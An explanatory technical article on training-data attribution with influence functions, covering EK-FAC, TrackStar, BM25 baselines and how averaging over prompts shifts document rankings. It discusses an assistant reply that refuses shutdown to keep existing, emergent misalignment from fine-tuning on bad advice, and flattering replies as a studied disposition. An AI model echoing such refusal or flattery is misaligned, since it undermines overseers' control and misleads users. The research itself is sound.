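# How averaging over prompts changes which training documents rank as most influential

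## Influence scores and the measurement they depend on

Training-data attribution means trying to trace a model's behaviour back to the documents it learned from. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts the text of its training documents well. If the trained model praises bad work lavishly, an attribution method gives every training document a score for its contribution to that behaviour, and someone can then read the highest-scoring documents. A training document can be anything the model trained on, such as a web page from pretraining, the long first phase on general text, or a single question and answer from fine-tuning, the shorter phase afterwards on chosen examples.

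An influence score estimates how the model's behavior would change if a document had counted for a little more or less in training. One could find out by training the model again without the document, which statisticians call leave-one-out retraining. But that takes one training run per document (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*), and a pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from a single trained model. The technique comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s. Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

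### The influence formula

Take any number $f(\theta)$ that one can compute from a model with parameters $\theta$, for instance the log-probability of one particular answer. This is the measurement function, or measurement for short. Now give document $z$ slightly more weight in the training loss (the total prediction error that training tries to minimise) and let the parameters settle again. The influence score of $z$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as that extra weight grows from zero:

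$$I_f(z) \;=\; \underbrace{\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}}_{\text{measurement gradient}}\;\underbrace{H^{-1}}_{\text{inverse curvature}}\;\underbrace{\bigl(-\nabla L(z,\theta)\bigr)}_{\text{document gradient}}$$

The measurement gradient, often called the query gradient, is the direction in parameter space that raises the measurement fastest. $L(z,\theta)$ is the model's loss on document $z$. Training lowers the loss, so the negative of the document gradient is the direction in which training on $z$ moves the parameters. The Hessian, $H$, measures how sharply the total training loss curves along each direction. Its inverse shrinks movement along steeply curved directions, where a step would worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the corpus, and keeps movement along flat ones. A document therefore scores high if training on it moves the parameters in directions that raise the measurement without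 much increasing the loss on other documents.

The middle factor, which accounts for curvature, can change which document ranks higher. In an invented model with two parameters, the measurement gradient is (1, 1), and the training loss has curvature 1 along the first parameter and 10 along the second. Document A moves the parameters by (1, 2) and document B by (2, 0). Without the curvature factor, A scores 3 and B scores 2. With it, A's second coordinate is divided by 10, so A scores 1.2 and B still scores 2.

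A positive score means that extra weight on the document raises the measurement, and a negative score means that extra weight lowers it. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention and flips the signs of other methods to match. This is necessary because many papers measure the model's loss on an answer, which falls as the log-probability rises. For example, *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), a study of how Wikipedia edits about animal welfare affect language models, gives the most negative scores to the documents whose removal would raise the loss most. Under the convention here, those documents have the most positive scores.

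### Stand-ins for the curvature, and a baseline without a model

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has $10^{18}$ entries. The formula requires the inverse of this matrix, and the main methods differ mostly in what they substitute for that inverse.

Gradient similarity replaces the curvature matrix $H$ with the identity matrix, so the score reflects only how well the document gradient aligns with the measurement gradient.

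Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. It approximates a layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other summarising the gradients at its outputs. It then uses data to correct the strength of each resulting component.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method designed to search a whole pretraining corpus of 365 million passages. TrackStar compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers and estimates the curvature from how gradients vary together, across both the training documents and the prompts. Including the prompts gives less weight to whatever all prompts of a task have in common, such as a fixed template. TrackStar then scales every gradient to length one, so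 that a document cannot rank at the top just because its gradient is large.

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the prompt, giving rare words more weight. In the version that Grosse and colleagues used to preselect documents, a word found in 100 documents out of a million has a weight of about 9.2, while a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. BM25 needs no gradients and no model, and it is used here as a baseline. If a gradient method returns the same documents as BM25, the extra computation was unnecessary. Chang and colleagues found BM25 better than the gradient method TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a given fact. TrackStar was better at retrieving passages that made the model likelier to produce the fact after one more training step on them, so a passage that contains the answer need not be one that influences it.

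### How closely the scores match retraining

The derivation assumes an infinitesimal change of weight and a model at the single lowest point of a well-behaved loss. Language models meet neither condition on the loss, since developers stop training before it reaches its minimum and many parameter settings do equally well. Grosse and colleagues say that influence functions have matched actual retraining poorly in neural networks. They instead interpret the score more modestly, as an estimate of how the model would shift if it gave the document more weight while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, likewise treats influence as a response to extra weight and not as a direct prediction of retraining without the document. Under this interpretation, the scores provide little information about large reorganisations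 during training, such as the formation of a new circuit inside the network.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in *Bergson*, a paper describing an open-source attribution library. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and compared the outcomes for 50 test passages with what the summed scores predicted. The rank correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, where 1 is perfect. A newer method, Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025), reached 0.98 by differentiating through the entire training run. Its task is somewhat different, because it predicts what one specific run would have produced on other data, with all randomness held fixed. It also needs the intermediate states of that run, and the developers of many open models have released only the final parameters, so the usual tools for pretraining documents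 are still the lower-correlation methods, EK-FAC and TrackStar.

Summing also has a drawback. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that scores for single documents tend to miss effects that documents have only as a group. For example, removing any one of ten near-copies of a document changes almost nothing, but removing all ten may change a great deal.

### The measurement is the analyst's choice

Nothing in the formula says what $f$ should be. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of one answer to one prompt,

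$$f(\theta) = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt};\, \theta),$$

and many later papers do the same or use the corresponding loss. It is easy to treat this as a technical default. Li and colleagues tested how much depends on it, using an image classifier simple enough that they could compute the true effect of each training example exactly. They kept the change to the training data and the training step fixed and varied only the measurement. Swapping the loss for the raw score the classifier gives an image's class, or for the margin by which that score beats its closest rival, produced substantially different rankings, although every one of them was exact. Two analysts can therefore disagree about the most influential documents without either having made an error. They asked about different quantities.

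The choice matters most when the behaviour of interest is a disposition, something the model tends to do across many situations. Flattery is a good example. A model may flatter a poet, a founder with a weak business plan, or a student with a muddled essay, and in each case it has countless ways to word the compliment. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that no single output captures such a behaviour, and that a ranking for a single prompt leans towards documents that resemble it on the surface. One alternative is to collect $n$ prompts that all call for the same disposition and take the mean:

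$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i;\, \theta)$$

A prompt-averaged measurement is the mean of a single-prompt measurement over a set of prompts. It goes into the same formula, since the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, and Quirke and colleagues include it as a ready-made option in their library. Brazilek and colleagues used this kind of measurement to score training documents on 80 questions about animal welfare together, and then on 90 general questions about the same companies and organisations. The second set helps identify documents that score well on any question mentioning a particular supermarket. These general questions are control prompts, which resemble the studied prompts but don't call for the behaviour.

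### Four kinds of influential document

A high score does not show why a document is influential. Suppose a user pastes in a clumsy poem about a lighthouse at dusk and asks whether it is ready for a magazine. The model replies that the poem is magnificent and that any editor would be lucky to print it. The measurement is the log-probability of that reply, and four training documents rank near the top.

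| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Document and prompt share words, names or phrases | A tourist brochure for a lighthouse, "best seen at dusk" |
| Topical overlap | Document and prompt are about the same subject, whether or not the document bears on the behaviour | A textbook chapter on metre and line breaks in poetry |
| Thematic relevance | The document shows or describes the behaviour, whatever its subject or wording | A story in which a courtier assures a general that his doomed battle plan is a work of genius |
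| Generic document | The document has a high score on almost every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the behaviour | A long page of courteous questions and answers that makes nearly any fluent reply more probable |

Someone studying flattery is looking for documents that share that theme, such as one about a courtier. Whether influential documents share an answer's specific content or only its theme also bears on what the model has learned. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language companion to the work of Grosse and colleagues, explains that if a model spliced its answers together from passages it had trained on, the influential documents for an answer should include some that express nearly the same thoughts. If they shared only a theme with the answer, that would suggest the model has learned a more abstract concept.

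More than one label can apply to the same document. A letter in which an editor gushes over a bad lighthouse poem has the words, the subject and the flattery, so it is hard to tell from its high rank which of them mattered. A document's theme also doesn't determine the sign of its score. An essay warning against flatterers is about flattery, but giving it more weight in training might make the flattering reply either more or less probable.

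An analyst can detect shared words, a shared subject or flattery by reading a document. Generic documents are harder to detect because they can look ordinary, so the analyst has to score them on unrelated prompts, such as a request to convert miles into kilometres. A large gradient is one known cause of a document being generic. Chang and colleagues scale gradients to length one partly because documents with unusually large gradients otherwise rank highly for many queries.

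### Emergent misalignment and LoRA

Several attribution experiments study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area makes it behave badly across many others. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its suggestions began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. This is a convenient test for attribution because the training documents and the prompt share no subject and hardly any words, so surface matching offers little help.

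Most of these experiments fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* so that fine-tuning would take less compute and memory. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$, adds to it a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only those two. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, thin matrices of rank 8 have about 197,000 trainable numbers instead of 151 million. Attribution also takes less compute, because it needs gradients only for $A$ and $B$.

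In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, collected ten answers to each of 44 prompts, and had a second model grade the answers for harmfulness. Their measurement gradient pools all the answers, weighting each by how far its grade is from the average for its prompt. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. When they removed the fifth of the examples with the highest influence scores and retrained, the rate fell to about 40%. Removing the lowest fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it. So a ranking can be informative about large groups of examples even though the underlying scores only loosely predict the effects of retraining on individual test passages.

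Emergent misalignment is a complicated test case because it varies across questions and responds to superficial features of the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 depending on the question, so the choice of prompts partly determines how misaligned a model appears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with risky financial advice and at first found that 40 examples of good advice reversed it, apparently permanently. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, further bad advice could misalign the model again.

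## What the ranking for a single prompt contains

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues ranked pretraining passages by their influence on a single reply from an AI assistant. A user says that an experiment is over and asks whether the assistant consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would prefer to continue existing. The researchers measured how passages affected the log-probability of this reply, and compared a model with 810 million parameters to one with 52 billion.

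For the smaller model, all of the top 20 passages shared short runs of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) with the conversation, but their meaning was at best vaguely related to it. One passage is about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another is a news report on an Israeli coalition that had lost its majority and so had no right to "continue existing". The only connection seems to be that the assistant's reply contains the words "continue existing".

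The larger model's top passages shared few tokens with the conversation. The first is a scene from a science-fiction novel in which Hal, a ship's computer, pleads with the departing crew to stay. In the second, a man dying of thirst in a desert encounters a snake. The researchers also searched a separate pool of passages preselected for words shared with the conversation, and the top passage there was a quarrel between the body parts of a chronically ill person. Grosse and colleagues see a common theme in all three, a desire to carry on when faced with an ending.

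This interpretation is tentative because it rests on a few passages. The Hal scene is about people leaving an AI behind, so topical overlap alone could explain its rank. The link to the illness passage is loose, and readers who look for a link will often find one. But the same readers found almost nothing in the small model's list, so generous reading can't easily explain the difference between the two models. Grosse and colleagues report the same trend towards abstraction in programming, mathematical reasoning and transfer between languages. However, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed passages with higher scores. The reply also came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores describe the pretrained model.

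Even the abstract matches depended on word order. A training passage had a sizeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. Influence was also spread over many passages, so the top 20 account for only a small part of the total influence on the reply.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

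Nobody can count how many of the top passages for a wish to go on existing are correct, because there is no answer key. Facts are easier to check. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model mT5 on about 1.5 million fill-in-the-blank examples from Wikipedia summaries. Existing annotations list the facts that each sentence states. For facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, the researchers tested whether attribution methods would rank the sentences stating those facts first.

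For each fact, each method ranked a shortlist of every example that states the fact, the 100 best matches from BM25, 100 examples with the same answer as the prompt and 100 random examples. The researchers included examples with the same answer because they had noticed that attribution methods tend to favour this kind of overlap with the prompt.

BM25 scored 77.6, on a scale where 100 means that a fact-stating sentence always comes first. TracIn, which adds up gradient similarity at several points during training, scored 62.4. Combining TracIn with a comparison of the model's internal representations gave the best attribution result, 67.7. In a later comparison by Chang and colleagues, BM25 also scored higher than TrackStar.

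TracIn overtook BM25 when Akyürek and colleagues removed most of the wording that prompts shared with training examples. They invented 5,000 entities and gave each one four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that a prompt and a training example could refer to the same thing in different words. On these facts TracIn scored 100 and BM25 87.7. TracIn again ranked only a shortlist, so it could do less well in a search of the full data. The invented facts also differed from the real ones because they could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

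A passage that states a fact may have taught the model very little. If the model already predicts the fact, its loss on the passage is close to zero, and so are the gradient and the influence score. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. A model can also infer one fact from another, for instance that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. And if hundreds of passages repeat a fact, each may contribute only a little.

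Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested this by retraining. They used the same Wikipedia examples and a smaller version of mT5, and picked 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. They removed 11,522 training examples, retrained the model, and compared its accuracy on the 50 facts with the 86% average for models retrained on the full data. One removal set contained every example that states one of the facts. Each of the others contained one method's highest-ranked examples.

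| Removed examples | Share of the fact-stating examples among them | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| All fact-stating examples | 100% | 9 points |
| BM25's top choices | 76% | 15 points |
| EK-FAC's top choices | 17% | 30 points |
| TRAK's top choices | 13% | 8 points |

TRAK is a gradient method that compresses each gradient by random projection. The examples it chose did no more damage than the fact-stating examples, so a gradient method does not always pick the examples that matter. EK-FAC's choices did more than three times as much damage, although they included only about a sixth of the fact-stating examples. The figures for the fact-stating examples and for BM25 come from three retrainings each and are noisy, but the EK-FAC figure is well above both.

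Removing the other examples EK-FAC chose also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same relation, by 11 points. This suggests that the model learned from some of them what kind of answer a relation takes, for example that a birthplace is usually a town. A fact-tracing benchmark would then count an example about a different person's birthplace as wrong, even though it influenced the model.

### A corpus split by a known property

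A more direct check is to first remove the suspected source from the training data and confirm that the model fails without it. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for small GPT-2-type models. They chose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that had that property.

Each test item pairs a correct sentence with a faulty one, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The researchers kept only items that the full model passed and the filtered model failed, because the removed sentences had evidently made the difference on those items. Then they scored a sample of 5 million training sentences and measured precision at 10, the share of the top ten sentences that have the property.

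The table gives their results for four points of grammar with the largest training corpus, 5.6 billion tokens. The attribution method is K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction. It was the best of the three gradient methods on grammar. "Hits" are sentences in K-FAC's top ten that have the property.

| Property | Correct and faulty sentence | Accuracy, full and filtered model | Precision at 10 | Hits that repeat the test sentence's own key word |
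|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98%, 91% | 86% | 89% |
| Words that need a negation or similar | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86%, 54% | 51% | 79% |
| Question word next to its noun | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59%, 45% | 50% | 99% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75%, 50% | 30% | 96% |

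The last column shows how closely the successful matches followed the test sentence's wording. When the test sentence contained "himself", nearly all of the reflexive sentences in the top ten did too, and hardly any contained "themselves" or "herself". BM25's 100% score on reflexives is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had identified those sentences by their pronouns. BM25 did as well as the best gradient method on question words and worse on the other two properties.

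These figures also come from a favourable set-up. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the faulty one, which cancels whatever the two have in common. An ordinary model answer doesn't come with a faulty version to subtract. When the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone, the results barely changed for "there" and question words but became much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore".

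Most of the top sentences without the property were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but its pronoun "his" agrees with "boy". For words like "anymore", many of the related sentences contained a negation but nothing else relevant. These sentences could reasonably count as indirect evidence that a model could learn from. But pronouns and negations are very common in English, so any ten sentences would probably include some.

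For facts, precision at 10 is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that name both entities of the fact, such as Paris and France. The best precision was 35% with a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 26% with one trained on Wikipedia. Under K-FAC, 19% of the sentences in the Wikipedia model's top ten named both entities and 66% named one. A smaller group expressed the relation for a different pair, for example by saying that some other city was the capital of Germany.

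The typical influential sentence for "Paris is the capital of France" mentions Paris or France but does not state the fact. One reason is that sentences with one of the names far outnumber sentences with both. Another is that Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to norm one, as TrackStar does, so a single city name makes up a large part of the gradient for a four-word line. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, like the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23."

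The facts experiment is weaker than the grammar experiment. Filtering lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, and only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other counted as known to the full model and unknown to the filtered one.

Sindlinger and colleagues also found, more encouragingly, that sentences with the property had a higher average score than the remaining sentences for most combinations of property, method and corpus size. But they scored sentences for each test pair separately and then compared the average scores of two large groups. They did not rank individual documents by their influence on a measurement averaged over prompts. A difference between group averages is also weak evidence about which sentences rank highest. For example, reflexives under K-FAC failed this comparison of averages, yet 30% of the top ten sentences had the property.

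### Distractors that copy the prompt

In the experiments so far, the same document often both shared words with the prompt and contained real evidence. Yu and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. For example, f2 returns v2 for any number. Each document explains a function in about 140 words, in a format such as a tutorial, test file or cheat sheet. The prompt is "The output of f2(67) is", and none of the training documents use the phrase "the output of".

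For every explanatory document, the researchers then added a distractor, a single line in the exact wording of the prompt but about an unrelated function, such as "The output of g2(31) is v2". It matches the prompt's answer format and ends in the right answer, but it contains no information about f2.

Recall here is the share of a function's explanatory documents that appear in the top k places of a method's ranking, where k is the number of such documents. The figures are averages over training sets with 1 to 50 documents per function.

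| Method | Recall without distractors | Recall with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| TRAK | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

BM25 holds up because the function's name is a rare word that none of that function's distractors contain. Without distractors, BM25 scored perfectly, so a word search was enough for the task. If the gradient methods were simply matching words, they should have done about as well, but even EK-FAC missed two fifths of the documents. Gradient rankings for a single prompt can therefore be poor for reasons unrelated to word overlap.

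Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to dilution. A document's score is the average of its tokens' scores, and only a few tokens contain the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three tokens in a 240-token tutorial score 40 each and the rest score zero. The tutorial's average is 0.5. A 12-token distractor in which one token scores 12 and the rest score zero has an average of 1, so it ranks higher even though its best token scores much lower.

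The usual training loss makes this worse. If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},$$

where the log-odds loss is $-\log\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$. When the model is 99% sure of a token, the usual loss keeps only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. After fine-tuning, the tokens that state the fact are often among those the model is surest of, so they add almost nothing to the document's score.

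Using the log-odds loss and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document fixes both problems. With both changes, EK-FAC's recall on the distractor task rose from 0.06 to 1.00, so the gradients already contained the evidence and the standard score had obscured it. The log-odds loss also helped on the Wikipedia facts, where Yu and colleagues judged the methods by retraining. Removing the documents EK-FAC selected lowered accuracy by 44 points instead of 30. Averaging only the top ten tokens made little further difference there, so dilution is probably less severe in that data.

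The distractor test's results depend on document length and score weighting as well as wording. The distractors are about 12 tokens long and the explanatory documents about 250, and averaging over tokens favours short documents whatever they contain. When Yu and colleagues added up the token scores instead, EK-FAC's recall with distractors was 0.44, so a good part of the fall from 0.59 to 0.06 was due to length. TRAK multiplies each score by a factor that is larger for documents the model predicts badly. The model predicted the distractors much worse than the explanatory documents, so the distractors got roughly twenty times the weight. Without that factor, TRAK's recall was 0.24.

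A highly ranked distractor may not be an error. The benchmark counts it as one because the distractor doesn't state the fact, but training on a line that has almost the same words as the prompt and ends in v2 may well make v2 a more probable answer to the prompt. An influence score is supposed to measure that effect.

### When the shared words did the teaching

Overlap with the prompt therefore doesn't prove that a document is irrelevant. Reflexive pronouns are the clearest example. Sentences with "himself" share that word with the test sentence, but the model also learned to use the word from them. Without the reflexive sentences, accuracy fell from 75% to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

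Sentences that name only one entity of a fact are a less certain case. Sindlinger and colleagues removed many of these along with the sentences that name both entities, because earlier work had shown that a model can still partly learn a fact when only the sentences naming both are removed. A sentence about Paris that never mentions France makes "Paris" a more likely answer in general, which helps when Paris is correct but can do harm when it isn't. In the researchers' example, removing Warsaw from the training data can lead the model to correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, where the full model had answered wrongly.

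The share of literal matches in a ranking also seems to depend on the model. For reflexives, precision at 10 was higher with small training corpora than with large ones, and with more training, related constructions took up more of the top ten. This fits the shift that Grosse and colleagues saw between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. But the largest model in the controlled experiment has only 356 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't test whether the trend continues at the sizes where the thematic matches appeared.

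A surface match can be influential even if it has little to do with the disposition being studied. In the example of the flattering reply about a lighthouse poem, the measurement is the log-probability of the whole reply, including the words about magazines, editors and poetry as well as the words that praise the poem. A document that makes any of these words more probable raises the measurement. Kowal and colleagues found that standard measurements brought up examples tied more to broad concepts in the prompt than to the trait they were looking for. A better approximation to the curvature would not remove such documents, because an exact influence score for that one reply would count them too.

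## What averaging does to the scores

An analyst who wants documents about flattery, not poetry or magazines, has to change the measurement, most simply by averaging it over many prompts that call for flattery. A little algebra shows which documents this moves up the ranking and which it moves down.

### The score under an average

Let $f_i$ be the measurement on prompt $i$, and let $I_i(z)$ be the influence score of document $z$ on that measurement. The prompt-averaged measurement is $F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i$. Only the first factor of the influence formula depends on the prompt, so

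$$I_F(z) \;=\; \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\bigl(-\nabla L(z)\bigr) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i(z).$$

The influence score is linear in the measurement, so the score for a measurement averaged over prompts equals the average of the single-prompt scores. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025), a study of how to combine influence scores, uses both forms of this equation.

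Because the influence score is linear in the prompt gradient, an analyst with 100 prompts can average their gradients and compare each document with that average once. This gives the same ranking as making 100 comparisons per document and averaging the results.

Averaging adds no information beyond the scores each document has on the individual prompts. A document with no influence on any of the prompts has no influence on their average. When a thematic document climbs the ranking, it's because the documents above it have fallen.

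The equation requires the curvature $H$ to be the same for every prompt. TrackStar estimates its curvature partly from the prompts, so its scores for a set of 100 prompts aren't exactly the mean of 100 separate runs. The equation still holds if each document's gradient is scaled to length one, because this multiplies all of that document's scores by the same number. Scaling each prompt's gradient changes the result, because it changes how much each prompt counts in the average.

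### Three parts of a measurement gradient

To see which documents fall, split each prompt's measurement gradient into three parts:

$$\nabla f_i = b + c + e_i .$$

The first part, $b$, comes from the behaviour and is the direction that makes flattery more likely whatever the subject. The second part, $c$, is common to all the prompts for other reasons. For example, every reply may be polite, fluent English addressed to a user. The third part, $e_i$, is specific to prompt $i$. In the running example, it covers the lighthouse, the magazine and the exact wording of the praise. By definition, the $e_i$ are deviations from what prompts of this kind have in common, so they average to zero over all the prompts the analyst might have written.

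The gradient of the averaged measurement is then

$$\nabla F = b + c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i ,$$

and only the last term shrinks as $n$ grows. If the $e_i$ are independent, its typical length falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A document's score splits in the same way, into a part from the behaviour, a part from whatever else the prompts share, and an average of prompt-specific parts that fades.

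*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model, in which each example's gradient is a signal shared by its whole dataset plus independent noise. That model has one shared signal, while the split above has two. Averaging the studied prompts' gradients recovers the sum $b + c$ but does not show how much of it is flattery and how much is, say, a common answer format. Separating the two requires control prompts, which share $c$ but lack $b$.

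The split also assumes that $b$ exists. The model might praise bad poems through one set of parameters and agree with mistaken opinions through quite another. The two kinds of prompt would then have little in common beyond $c$, most of what an observer would call flattery would end up in the $e_i$, and averaging would remove it along with topics such as lighthouses. Whether a disposition has a common direction is an empirical question about the particular model.

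### Three documents and twenty prompts

Suppose an analyst scores three documents on 20 prompts that call for flattery. The lighthouse brochure, a lexical match, scores 10 on the lighthouse prompt and 0 on the other 19. The story of the courtier, a thematic match, scores 1 on every prompt. The long page of courteous questions and answers, which is generic, scores 3 on every prompt. The table shows how their average scores and ranking change as the analyst adds prompts, starting with the lighthouse prompt.

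| Number of prompts | Lexical | Thematic | Generic | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 | Lexical, generic, thematic |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | Generic, lexical, thematic |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Generic, then a tie |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Generic, thematic, lexical |

The lexical match's average score over $n$ prompts is $10/n$, so the generic document ranks first from four prompts onward. The thematic document ties with the lexical match at 10 prompts and passes it at 11. The generic document's score is three times the thematic document's for any number of prompts, because both scores come entirely from the shared parts of the gradient.

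The example makes small sets of prompts look more effective than they are, because each new prompt adds lexical matches of its own. Suppose that every prompt has 50 documents that score 10 on it and 0 on the other prompts. With one prompt, 50 lexical matches outrank the courtier. With five prompts, 250 do, each averaging 2, and with nine prompts, 450 do. Past ten prompts, they all drop below the courtier at once because the example gives them identical scores. Real scores are spread out, so the change would be more gradual. Still, averaging over a handful of prompts can push a thematic document further down the list before a larger set brings it up, so an analyst who tries five prompts and sees no improvement hasn't shown that averaging fails.

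### Variety counts for more than number

The fading of the prompt-specific part depends on prompts being different from one another. Let $s$ be the standard deviation, across documents, of the scores that come from overlap with one prompt. Let $r$ be the correlation between the overlap scores on any two prompts. The variance of the averaged overlap score is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\bigl(n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2\bigr) \;=\; s^2\Bigl(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\Bigr).$$

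The second term in the brackets goes to zero as $n$ grows, but the first doesn't depend on $n$. The table shows the remaining standard deviation, in units of $s$, for a few illustrative values.

| Correlation between prompts | 10 prompts | 20 prompts | 100 prompts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

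At a correlation of 0.2, averaging over 100 prompts leaves 0.46$s$, which is only slightly less than 20 prompts leave and about what five independent prompts would leave. At a correlation of 0.05, 20 prompts leave 0.31$s$, which is lower than any number of prompts correlated at 0.2 could reach.

In the three-part split, correlated overlap belongs to $c$. If every prompt asks for an opinion of a poem, a textbook chapter on metre gets a little credit from each one. Averaging preserves that credit just as it preserves the credit for flattery, so adding a hundred more poems would only make the estimate of $b + c$ more precise, without removing the contribution from poetry.

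An analyst can get a rough idea of the problem before scoring any documents by computing the dataset's coherence, which Kim and colleagues measure as the average cosine between the gradients of different questions. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the coherence is $k$ and every gradient has length one, the squared length of the average of $n$ gradients is $k + (1-k)/n$, the same expression as above. A high coherence could mean that the prompts share the behaviour strongly or that they share something irrelevant. A very low coherence is more informative because it suggests that the prompts' gradients have hardly any direction in common, wanted or unwanted.

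### Larger corpora need more prompts

A ranking is about extremes, and among millions of documents a few will have high overlap scores by chance. Suppose that overlap scores are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, one per document. The largest of $N$ draws is then close to $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$. For 5 million documents this is about 5.6$s$, which is slightly pessimistic because the largest draw is nearer 5.2$s$ on average. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides it by $\sqrt{n}$. A thematic document with a mean score of $m$ therefore comes out ahead of all the noise when

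$$n \;>\; 2\ln N \left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^{2}.$$

If $m$ is 0.5$s$, the thematic document needs roughly 120 independent prompts to score above the noise. Even then, it would do so only somewhat more often than not, because its own score is noisy too. A comfortable margin would take closer to 200 prompts, and reaching the top 20 takes about 80.

The next table applies the formula to training sets of three sizes: the 5,900 fine-tuning examples that Paulo and colleagues used, 5 million documents, and the 365 million passages that TrackStar searched. The thematic documents are hypothetical, and the numbers of prompts are rounded.

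| Training documents | Prompts needed if $m$ = 0.5$s$ | Prompts needed if $m$ = 0.25$s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,900 | 70 | 280 |
| 5 million | 120 | 490 |
| 365 million | 160 | 630 |

The largest training set has about 60,000 times as many documents as the smallest but needs only a little over twice as many prompts. The strength of the theme matters much more, because halving a document's thematic score quadruples the number of prompts needed. This favours choosing prompts that bring out the behaviour strongly over collecting more of them.

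These figures also assume that the correlation between prompts is zero. If it were 0.2, the largest overlap score among 5 million documents would be about 2.5$s$ even with an unlimited number of prompts, far above the thematic document's 0.5$s$. That document could rank first only if the correlation were below about 0.01. Any realistic set of prompts has a higher correlation than that, so averaging alone is unlikely to rank a weakly thematic document first in a pretraining corpus.

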